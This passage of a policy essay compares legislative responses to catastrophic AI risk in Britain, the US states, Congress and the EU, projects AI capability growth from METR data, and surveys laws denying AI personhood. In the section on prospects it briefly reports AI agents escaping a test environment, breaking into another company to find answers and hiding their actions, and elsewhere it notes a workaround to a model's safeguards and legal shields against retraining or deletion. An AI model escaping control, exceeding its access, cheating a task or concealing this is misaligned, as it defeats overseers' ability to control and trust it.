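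Burnham's promises in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) were mostly about capacity and diplomacy. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for uses including testing frontier AI and defending public services from cyberattacks. He hoped to reach an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them independent testing, but his promises included no bill requiring either.

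### Laws in three American states

The earliest relevant resolution was California's, in which the legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2018. Researchers had agreed on the 23 principles the year before, at the same conference centre where scientists discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. One principle called for planning and mitigation of catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

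The legislature first approved binding rules on the subject six years later, in Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and undergo audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder bill from Wiener, SB 53.

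The 2018 resolution probably had little to do with either bill. ChatGPT later made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Those events explain the bills' timing much better. The resolution also gave Newsom no reason to sign SB 1047, since a governor can endorse planning for catastrophe and still object to a particular plan.

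Under SB 53, large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some urgent cases. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the law protects employees who report dangers. These details come from the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), a memorandum for a committee considering, among other subjects, AI exceeding human control.

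New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Illinois went further than California by requiring annual independent audits, with fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

According to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Illinois legislators modelled their bill on the New York and California laws, as industry lobbyists had urged in the hope of creating a de facto national standard. The state senate passed it by 52 votes to 5. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had filed another frontier AI bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), in February. The bill the senate passed therefore developed from earlier binding texts. An obscure earlier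 resolution could exist in either state, but it would add little to an explanation that already includes two model laws and support from the companies the bill would regulate.

New York and Illinois are thus evidence that legislators do not need to acknowledge a danger before they regulate it. Acknowledgments may still be useful, especially for the first state to regulate. Legislators elsewhere could copy California only because somebody there had already done the slower work of persuading colleagues.

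In this case the main acknowledgment came after the laws. On September 3, 2026, five sponsors of the three state laws, including Wiener and Edly-Allen, called on AI companies to agree on an externally verifiable way to slow development. They feared that technology was advancing faster than governments could act. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) adds that the sponsors did not see such an agreement as a replacement for government action. Much the same correction restored support for a carbon tax in the nudge experiments. The statement also suggests that the legislators who know these laws best do not consider them sufficient.

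### Congress, preemption and the race with China

The US Congress has produced several proposals but no general law on catastrophic AI risk. In June 2026 Representative Brad Sherman offered a sense-of-Congress provision, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), as an amendment to a larger bill. It calls for the government to work with frontier AI companies on research into controlling AI's ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or goals of its own. The provision acknowledges a serious danger, but even complete success would produce a research programme rather than regulation, so the absence of a later regulatory law would not count as a failure.

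In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a binding ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders' office, describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to progress because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favoured faster AI development.

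Other federal bills would impose weaker duties but have broader appeal. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers disclose their most advanced systems to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. The department would test for loss of control and recommend permanent oversight, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that supports the bill. The FRONTIER Act, described in the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, combines transparency rules, independent audits, incident reports and an emergency power. It would also override state law on three specific functions.

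Some acknowledgments work against regulation. In 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, submitted *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage*, a resolution on keeping America's lead in AI. It would have the Senate affirm that American primacy is "a national imperative" and emphasise that American companies must build the next generation of models in the United States. It does not mention any risk of losing control of those models. Opponents of regulation can cite the resolution, and anyone who wants to slow development would have to explain why that would not help China.

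Coons and Cotton did, however, favour strict regulation of exports. They praised limits on selling advanced chips to China and called for American companies to have first access to those chips. They did not endorse any safety rules in their text.

State legislators have also used non-binding texts to defend their power to regulate. Ohio senators introduced *Urge Congress to reject moratorium on state regulation of AI*, a resolution asking Congress not to suspend state AI laws. The legislature's page records it as introduced but not adopted. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip such a moratorium from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with his policy.

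The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and the state replaced the law with a weaker one in 2026, though not necessarily because of the lawsuit. Federal opposition also matters for the frontier AI laws, because a federal statute could override them even if state legislators remained fully committed to them.

The federal government's most forceful action against an AI model in 2026 relied on an existing law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to order Anthropic to block foreigners from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials worried that a way around Fable 5's safeguards could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the order by the end of the month. As with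 greenhouse gases and the Clean Air Act, officials found they already had a usable power while Congress was still debating new ones.

### The European Parliament and the AI Act

The EU has the broadest binding law on AI, and the European Parliament requested legislation before that law passed. In 2017, Parliament asked for rules on robotics. On October 20, 2020, it adopted two resolutions formally asking the European Commission for legislation. The first, approved by 559 votes to 44, sought an ethical framework for AI. The second, approved by 626 to 25, sought rules on who should pay when AI causes harm. Members attached draft regulations to both.

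The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, in April 2021. But its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation in July 2019, and the Commission had published a detailed plan in February 2020. The first resolution therefore looks largely like a by-product of legislation that was already planned, as the Parliament's 2011 resolution on data protection was.

The liability resolution is a useful comparison because the same legislators adopted it on the same day with even more support. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 but gave up on it in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. The Commission's commitment to the bill and national governments' willingness to agree to it mattered more than the strength of the Parliament's request, which cannot explain the difference in outcome.

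Neither 2020 resolution explains the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for these models. Legislators added them during negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the subject urgent. Under the final Act, which came into force in stages from August 2024, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Parliament influenced these rules mainly through its power to amend and reject the bill, as it had with the General Data Protection Regulation.

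The Act also gave the Commission's new AI Office powers that the British institute lacks. The table compares both bodies with California's arrangements under SB 53.

| | Britain: AI Security Institute | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on frontier developers | None | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents |
| Responsible body | Institute within government | Existing emergency office and attorney general | New AI Office |
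| Specialist testing | Yes, with more than 100 experts | No new testing body | Yes |
| Power to demand information | No | Limited to required reports and ordinary legal powers | Yes |
| Power to punish | No | Civil penalties | Fines |

Britain has expertise but imposes no duties, so it would probably gain more from adopting duties like California's than from passing another statement of concern. California has no specialist inspectorate and would likewise probably gain more from building expertise like Britain's.

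### Prospects in Britain and the United States

Laws in other fields have tended to follow acknowledgments when someone had already written a bill, rival parties competed over the issue, and an alarming event drew attention to it. A standing expert body has also helped, but strong opponents have delayed or weakened many proposals. The AI campaigns now have some of these advantages.

Several bills have already been drafted on both sides of the Atlantic, some with detailed powers and penalties. The alarming event came in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Sobel, Sanders and the state sponsors all cited this or similar incidents. NC12 already existed by then, a favourable order of events under Kingdon's theory of policy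 windows.

Party competition over AI risk is weaker than it was over climate. ControlAI has supporters in every large British party, but its best-known ones are backbenchers, peers and former ministers. No rival for power has visibly adopted its demand the way David Cameron adopted the climate bill. In Congress, concern about superintelligence is shared across left and right. That makes alliances like the one between Hawley and Blumenthal possible, but it also makes it hard for either party to use the issue against the other.

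The opponents also have good access to ministers. The Forum post counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The post notes that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI concentrates on MPs and peers. But ministers decide which government bills to introduce, so a campaign that wins over backbenchers still has to reach ministers. Most leading models also come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Sobel's ban would affect London-based Google DeepMind but could not stop a laboratory in California.

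The most likely British law is therefore narrower than the one the campaigners want. A statute giving the AI Security Institute access to models before release would fit the government's earlier plan and Kendall's preference for specific measures, and it would address one of the ten gaps the committee identified. NC12 has the advantage that it can be attached to a government bill, although ministers have not adopted the clause. In the United States, a federal transparency law that overrides some state rules seems more likely than a ban, because it could win support from companies that want a single standard. Whether it would strengthen regulation depends on how much state law it displaced.

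### How far AI might advance before a law passes

The climate campaign began in May 2005, and the Climate Change Act became law 42 months later, in November 2008. A similar wait could have very different consequences for AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if a model can complete it on half of its attempts. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks.

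If that pace held, the length of tasks that models can handle would double nearly 12 times in 42 months (42 ÷ 3.6), making it about 3,250 times as long. METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 3,250 gives about 88,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work. Nobody can test a model on tasks that long, so the figure is best taken as an illustration of how much could change in 42 months at this pace.

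The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The North Dakota memorandum cites about four months, which gives 10.5 doublings and a 1,450-fold increase. A doubling time of seven months, which METR estimated in early 2025 for the previous six years, gives six doublings and a 64-fold increase. Even a 64-fold increase would turn a 27-hour task into one that takes most of a year of full-time work.

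The next table applies METR's latest rate to other routes to a law.

| Route | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| UK climate campaign to Climate Change Act | 42 | 11.7 |
| Commission's AI Act proposal to first entry into force | 39 | 10.9 |
| Introduction of SB 1047 to signature of SB 53 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Edly-Allen's first 2026 bill to signature of SB 315 | 5 | 1.4 |

If ControlAI's campaign took as long as the climate campaign, Britain would have a law in June 2028. That is 18 months after December 2026, enough time for a 27-hour horizon to double five more times, to about five months of full-time work. If legislators wrote a bill around the systems they saw at the start, it could be outdated before it passed. Both the Climate Change Act and the AI Act reduce this problem by letting officials update some targets or thresholds without a whole new law.

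Illinois acted quickly partly because two other states had already written most of the text. But the law does not take effect immediately, and sources disagree on the date. The North Dakota memorandum gives January 1, 2028, while *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the start of 2027. If the later date is correct, five more doublings would occur between the governor's signature and the first day companies had to comply.

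## AI welfare: legislatures have mostly denied it in advance

AI welfare means the interests that AI systems would have if events could be good or bad for them. A kick is bad for a dog in this sense, while a dent in a car is bad for the owner but not for the car. It is uncertain whether any AI system is, or could become, like the dog in this respect.

Whether an AI system matters morally depends largely on whether it could be conscious, meaning able to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. Some philosophers think the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, while others think it requires a living body. Asking the system doesn't help much, because language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, and may imitate those descriptions without feeling anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reviews arguments from philosophers that an AI system with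 sufficiently complex goals and preferences could matter morally without being conscious.

In a survey cited in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The essay accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) also consider today's systems unlikely to be conscious, given how they are built, but do not dismiss the possibility of artificial consciousness.

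Legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, is separate from welfare. Companies have it although they feel nothing. American law does not grant it to animals but still protects them from cruelty. A legislature could therefore protect AI systems without making them persons, or make them persons for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

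In February 2017 the European Parliament considered AI personhood because members worried that someone injured by a robot that makes its own decisions may be unable to identify anyone legally responsible. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), they asked the Commission to examine six possible solutions. Most involved insurance or compensation funds. The last was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

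Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian in a way its maker and owner couldn't have foreseen. If the robot were an electronic person with money set aside in its name, the pedestrian could claim that money without proving that a human was at fault. This status would make the robot liable without protecting it. The principles for engineers attached to the resolution are about keeping people safe from robots, and members added that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

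In an open letter to the European Commission in April 2018, more than 150 experts in fields such as robotics, law and ethics objected to giving robots legal personality. They argued that the idea exaggerated what robots could do and would help manufacturers escape responsibility. A manufacturer could put a small sum in the robot's name, and victims could then sue only the robot. The experts also rejected the comparison with companies, because companies have people to run and represent them. In 2019 a group advising the Commission concluded that robots did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute any harm they caused to existing people or organisations.

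In October 2020, a newly elected European Parliament agreed that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary. Its resolution on who should pay when AI causes harm, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), explains that the damage nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems. The Parliament's draft law treated AI systems as having "neither legal personality nor human conscience". VUB's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, an academic's blog post, criticizes this decision for leaving the EU to patch its existing rules. Electronic personhood does not appear in the AI Act or in the liability directive that the Commission later abandoned. In 2024 the EU extended its product liability rules to software, which kept manufacturers responsible.

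The 2017 resolution is therefore a poor example of an acknowledgment of AI welfare that did not lead to regulation. Members asked for a study of one way to compensate people, and the experts who examined that option advised against it.

### Exclusion statutes in American states

Several American states have passed exclusion statutes, which deny AI systems legal personhood or declare them not conscious. The early statutes were mainly about animals and rivers.

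Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, gives a detailed history of the first of these bills, which Representative Tammy Nichols introduced in Idaho in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Farming businesses had told Nichols they feared that legal personhood for animals would interfere with their work. When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking that status, Nichols replied that nobody was and that the bill was "proactive". The first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which might have included human beings and companies, so Nichols replaced that draft within a week. The Idaho Senate approved the new version 30 to 5.

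In Utah, a group that wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake opposed a similar bill in 2024. The bill became law, and it prevents government bodies from recognising personhood in AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review reports that legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave a local river legal rights.

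| State | Year | Form of the law | Main concerns behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Ban on granting personhood | Farming and the use of natural resources |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Definition of "person" | Digital systems replacing human government |
| Utah | 2024 | Ban on granting or recognising personhood | Legal rights for animals and nature |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Definition of "person" | AI companions, chief executives and election candidates |

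The North Dakota entry comes from Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). Tennessee's law is the first of the four to focus on machines. According to FastDemocracy, it passed by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, and its definition of "person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine".

Published counts of these laws vary. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022, and four of those bills became law. Liebman counts only Idaho and Utah as having true nonpersonhood statutes, because North Dakota's legislators removed an outright ban from their bill and settled for a definition. Tennessee's law would not add to the total under that test. The Regulatory Review counts at least nine states, but it combines laws and bills and lists Tennessee's as pending. In mid-September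 2026, after AI Frontiers published its count, a Kentucky legislator announced another bill, which would probably bring the total to thirteen states.

In March 2026 the Oklahoma House voted 94 to 2 for Representative Cody Maynard's bill to deny AI systems personhood. The bill then died in the state senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. Maynard may reintroduce some version of it, but Oklahoma representatives can pursue only eight bills a year. The vote shows that almost nobody in the House wanted to defend AI personhood, but it is weak evidence that legislators considered the subject urgent.

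Unlike most symbolic measures, exclusion statutes bind courts and officials. They change little for now because AI systems already had no legal rights. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through their rulings. That effect is probably small, because American courts have consistently refused to treat animals as legal persons and have often told campaigners to take the question to a legislature.

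### What Ohio's bill would ban and what it would declare

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood", so they could not marry, own property, serve as company directors or bear liability. The bill also asserts as fact that AI systems are "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state", and says none shall "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

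A legislature can decide who may own property, but it cannot determine by vote whether a system is conscious. Declaring AI systems nonsentient could still affect later law. If Ohio later protected all "sentient beings" from cruelty, a judge would have to exclude AI systems unless legislators had changed the declaration, regardless of the scientific evidence by then. A ban on personhood alone would not create this problem, because cruelty laws already protect animals that are not legal persons. The declaration is therefore a greater obstacle to AI welfare law than the personhood ban, though it has less practical effect today.

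The Ohio bill would also require owners to supervise AI systems that could affect public safety, and require owners or developers to report incidents that caused death, serious injury or major property damage. These duties would be binding regulation, but the bill names no agency to receive the reports and sets no deadline or fine. It had not become law by September 2026.

### The sponsors' reasons

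The reason for denying AI personhood with the broadest appeal is human accountability. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard says the law should ensure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The concern is bipartisan. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, the Democrat sponsoring the Kentucky bill, wants to prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

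Some critics of the statutes share this worry. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, opposes AI personhood at present because victims might be able to sue only the AI, which would have less money than its developer. But Kalantry also describes a more direct remedy from California, where defendants in civil cases can no longer argue that their AI acted autonomously. A ban on personhood blocks only one possible basis for that argument. The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that courts in some states have a more pressing problem in deciding whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since different liability rules apply to each.

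Other sponsors give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, believes that only humans bear the image of God and that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". Mark Pody, a Tennessee sponsor, contrasted AI with "God-created life" in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026). *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2026) similarly presents rights as a gift from the Creator. No discovery about machines would change this view, so a promise to review the science would mean little to a legislator who holds it.

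Child safety is the reason that fits the statutes least. The Tennessee sponsors cited teenagers who died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots, but changing the definition of "person" does not require chatbot companies to do anything. Maynard proposed such a requirement in a separate bill, which would have barred companies from offering human-like AI companions to minors. That bill also passed the Oklahoma House and died in the state senate.

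There is little sign that exclusion statutes encourage or prevent such duties. In 2026 Idaho passed a law restricting how chatbots interact with people, four years after its exclusion statute. Colorado, Connecticut, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed chatbot laws that year without first enacting an exclusion statute. Public alarm about chatbots is a simpler explanation for all six laws.

### The lack of a way to reopen the question

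The Regulatory Review essay's main criticism is that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date, provides for a scientific review, or distinguishes current AI systems from later ones. A legislature that was wrong about AI consciousness would have no scheduled occasion to discover its mistake. The essay proposes that a ban should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that they should have to review it if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

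A later legislature can repeal these laws by an ordinary vote, so the essay goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently. In practice, somebody would have to put time and political influence into a repeal that few voters were asking for. A challenge to Utah's law from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animal personhood, may test a different limit, because the group argues that legislators made a decision that belongs to the courts.

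The essay cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996 as a warning. In it, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using certain funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the CDC depended on Congress for money, while most research on AI consciousness does not depend on funding from the Idaho or Utah legislature. State universities and regulators might still avoid a subject that their legislature had declared settled.

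An expiry date would also be more reliable than a promised review. Legislators can hold a review and change nothing, or ignore the deadline, as the Spanish government did with its great apes bill. A ban with an expiry date ends without anyone having to act. Supporters of exclusion would reasonably object that a deadlocked legislature could then lose the ban by accident, but this would only put the state back where most others are, with no rights for AI systems and no statute ruling them out.

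### What a positive acknowledgment could do

No legislature appears to have formally acknowledged AI welfare as a possible concern. AI Frontiers and Liebman name none in their accounts, though an obscure motion could have escaped notice. Judging what such an acknowledgment would achieve therefore depends on comparisons, and the closest is with animal welfare.

| Starting condition | Animals when EU governments recognised sentience in 1997 | AI systems in late 2026 |
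|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Broad agreement that mammals and birds can suffer | Experts disagree about whether AI could ever do so |
| Cruelty law | More than a century of it in some countries | None |
| Organised supporters | Large, long-established charities | A small, recent movement |
| Body to carry out duties | Farming ministries and veterinary inspectors | None with this task |

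The lack of cruelty law for AI systems may matter most. European governments were already regulating slaughter and cages when they recognised animal sentience, so recognition could influence laws that inspectors knew how to enforce. A vet can usually tell that a cow is injured, but there is no accepted way to tell whether a language model is suffering. It is also unclear what an inspector would count, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Hoel and Aguirre argue that this swarm-like character makes such systems unsuitable for personhood even if they are conscious.

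If a legislature declared that AI systems might have interests, it would have no obvious law to pass next, so on Kingdon's theory attention would probably move elsewhere. The declaration could still give researchers a text to cite when asking for funds, and make it harder for officials to treat the question as settled. But a sympathetic resolution in one state might also prompt a binding denial in another, since Liebman regards the exclusion statutes as a backlash against attempts to recognise rights for animals, nature and AI.

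A legislature would probably build more capacity by ordering a study of AI welfare than by making a declaration. The order could appoint a committee, fund its staff, set a deadline for its report, and let it question AI companies about their own research. Anthropic, for example, has called its model's moral status "deeply uncertain", and in April 2026 it published research on emotion-like patterns inside the model that affect its behaviour. The researchers warned that their findings do not show whether the model feels anything. An independent committee could check such work, which matters because companies might use claims about their models' moral status to resist regulation.

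Existing bodies could take on the task. AI Frontiers suggests state committees or a federal one such as the National AI Advisory Committee, and The Regulatory Review points to Britain's Animal Sentience Committee. North Dakota has already both denied AI personhood and approved a study of AI, though not of AI welfare. According to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), its legislators approved the study, which covers AI's wider effects, a month after the personhood bill became law.

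Legislatures have sometimes ordered a study in place of a rule, as in the 2002 farm law. That risk is smaller for AI welfare because no well-developed bill exists for a study to displace. A cursory study could still do harm if it found no evidence of suffering and legislators took that as proof that there was none.

### Whether recognition would blur human responsibility

Hoel and Aguirre oppose almost any rights for AI because they expect such rights to lead to more until humans lose power. They are especially worried about companies run entirely by AI, a form they say Delaware is exploring. Their argument resembles the precursor hypothesis, since they expect a modest first step to make larger ones likely. The history of other acknowledgments suggests that larger steps are far from automatic. They might come more easily for AI than for animals, however, because AI systems could argue their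 own case and some companies could profit from the result.

Some supporters of AI personhood think it would increase accountability. In work described by AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an advanced system able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose by breaking the law. Their argument is about incentives, so it would apply even to a system that felt nothing. AI Frontiers acknowledges the risk that a capable system could use property rights to accumulate wealth and power at people's expense.

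Neither argument is directly about welfare. The law can protect an animal's interests while holding a human responsible for the damage it does. A farmer must not be cruel to a bull and may also have to pay if it injures someone. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution gives animals as an example of a risk for which many national laws hold people liable without proof of fault. A legislature could likewise acknowledge that AI systems might have interests and state in the same text that their developers and owners remain liable for the damage they cause.

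The more difficult conflict is over control. If the law protected an AI system from deletion or retraining, engineers might be unable to correct a dangerous one. To avoid this, a legislature could start by limiting what companies build. Hoel and Aguirre recommend designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Liebman cites, has called for a moratorium on research that could create artificial suffering. Either policy would reduce the risk of mistreating AI systems without giving them rights. But a regulator could not enforce such a limit without some way to judge which designs might be conscious, so even opponents of AI rights have a reason to want the research a study could fund.
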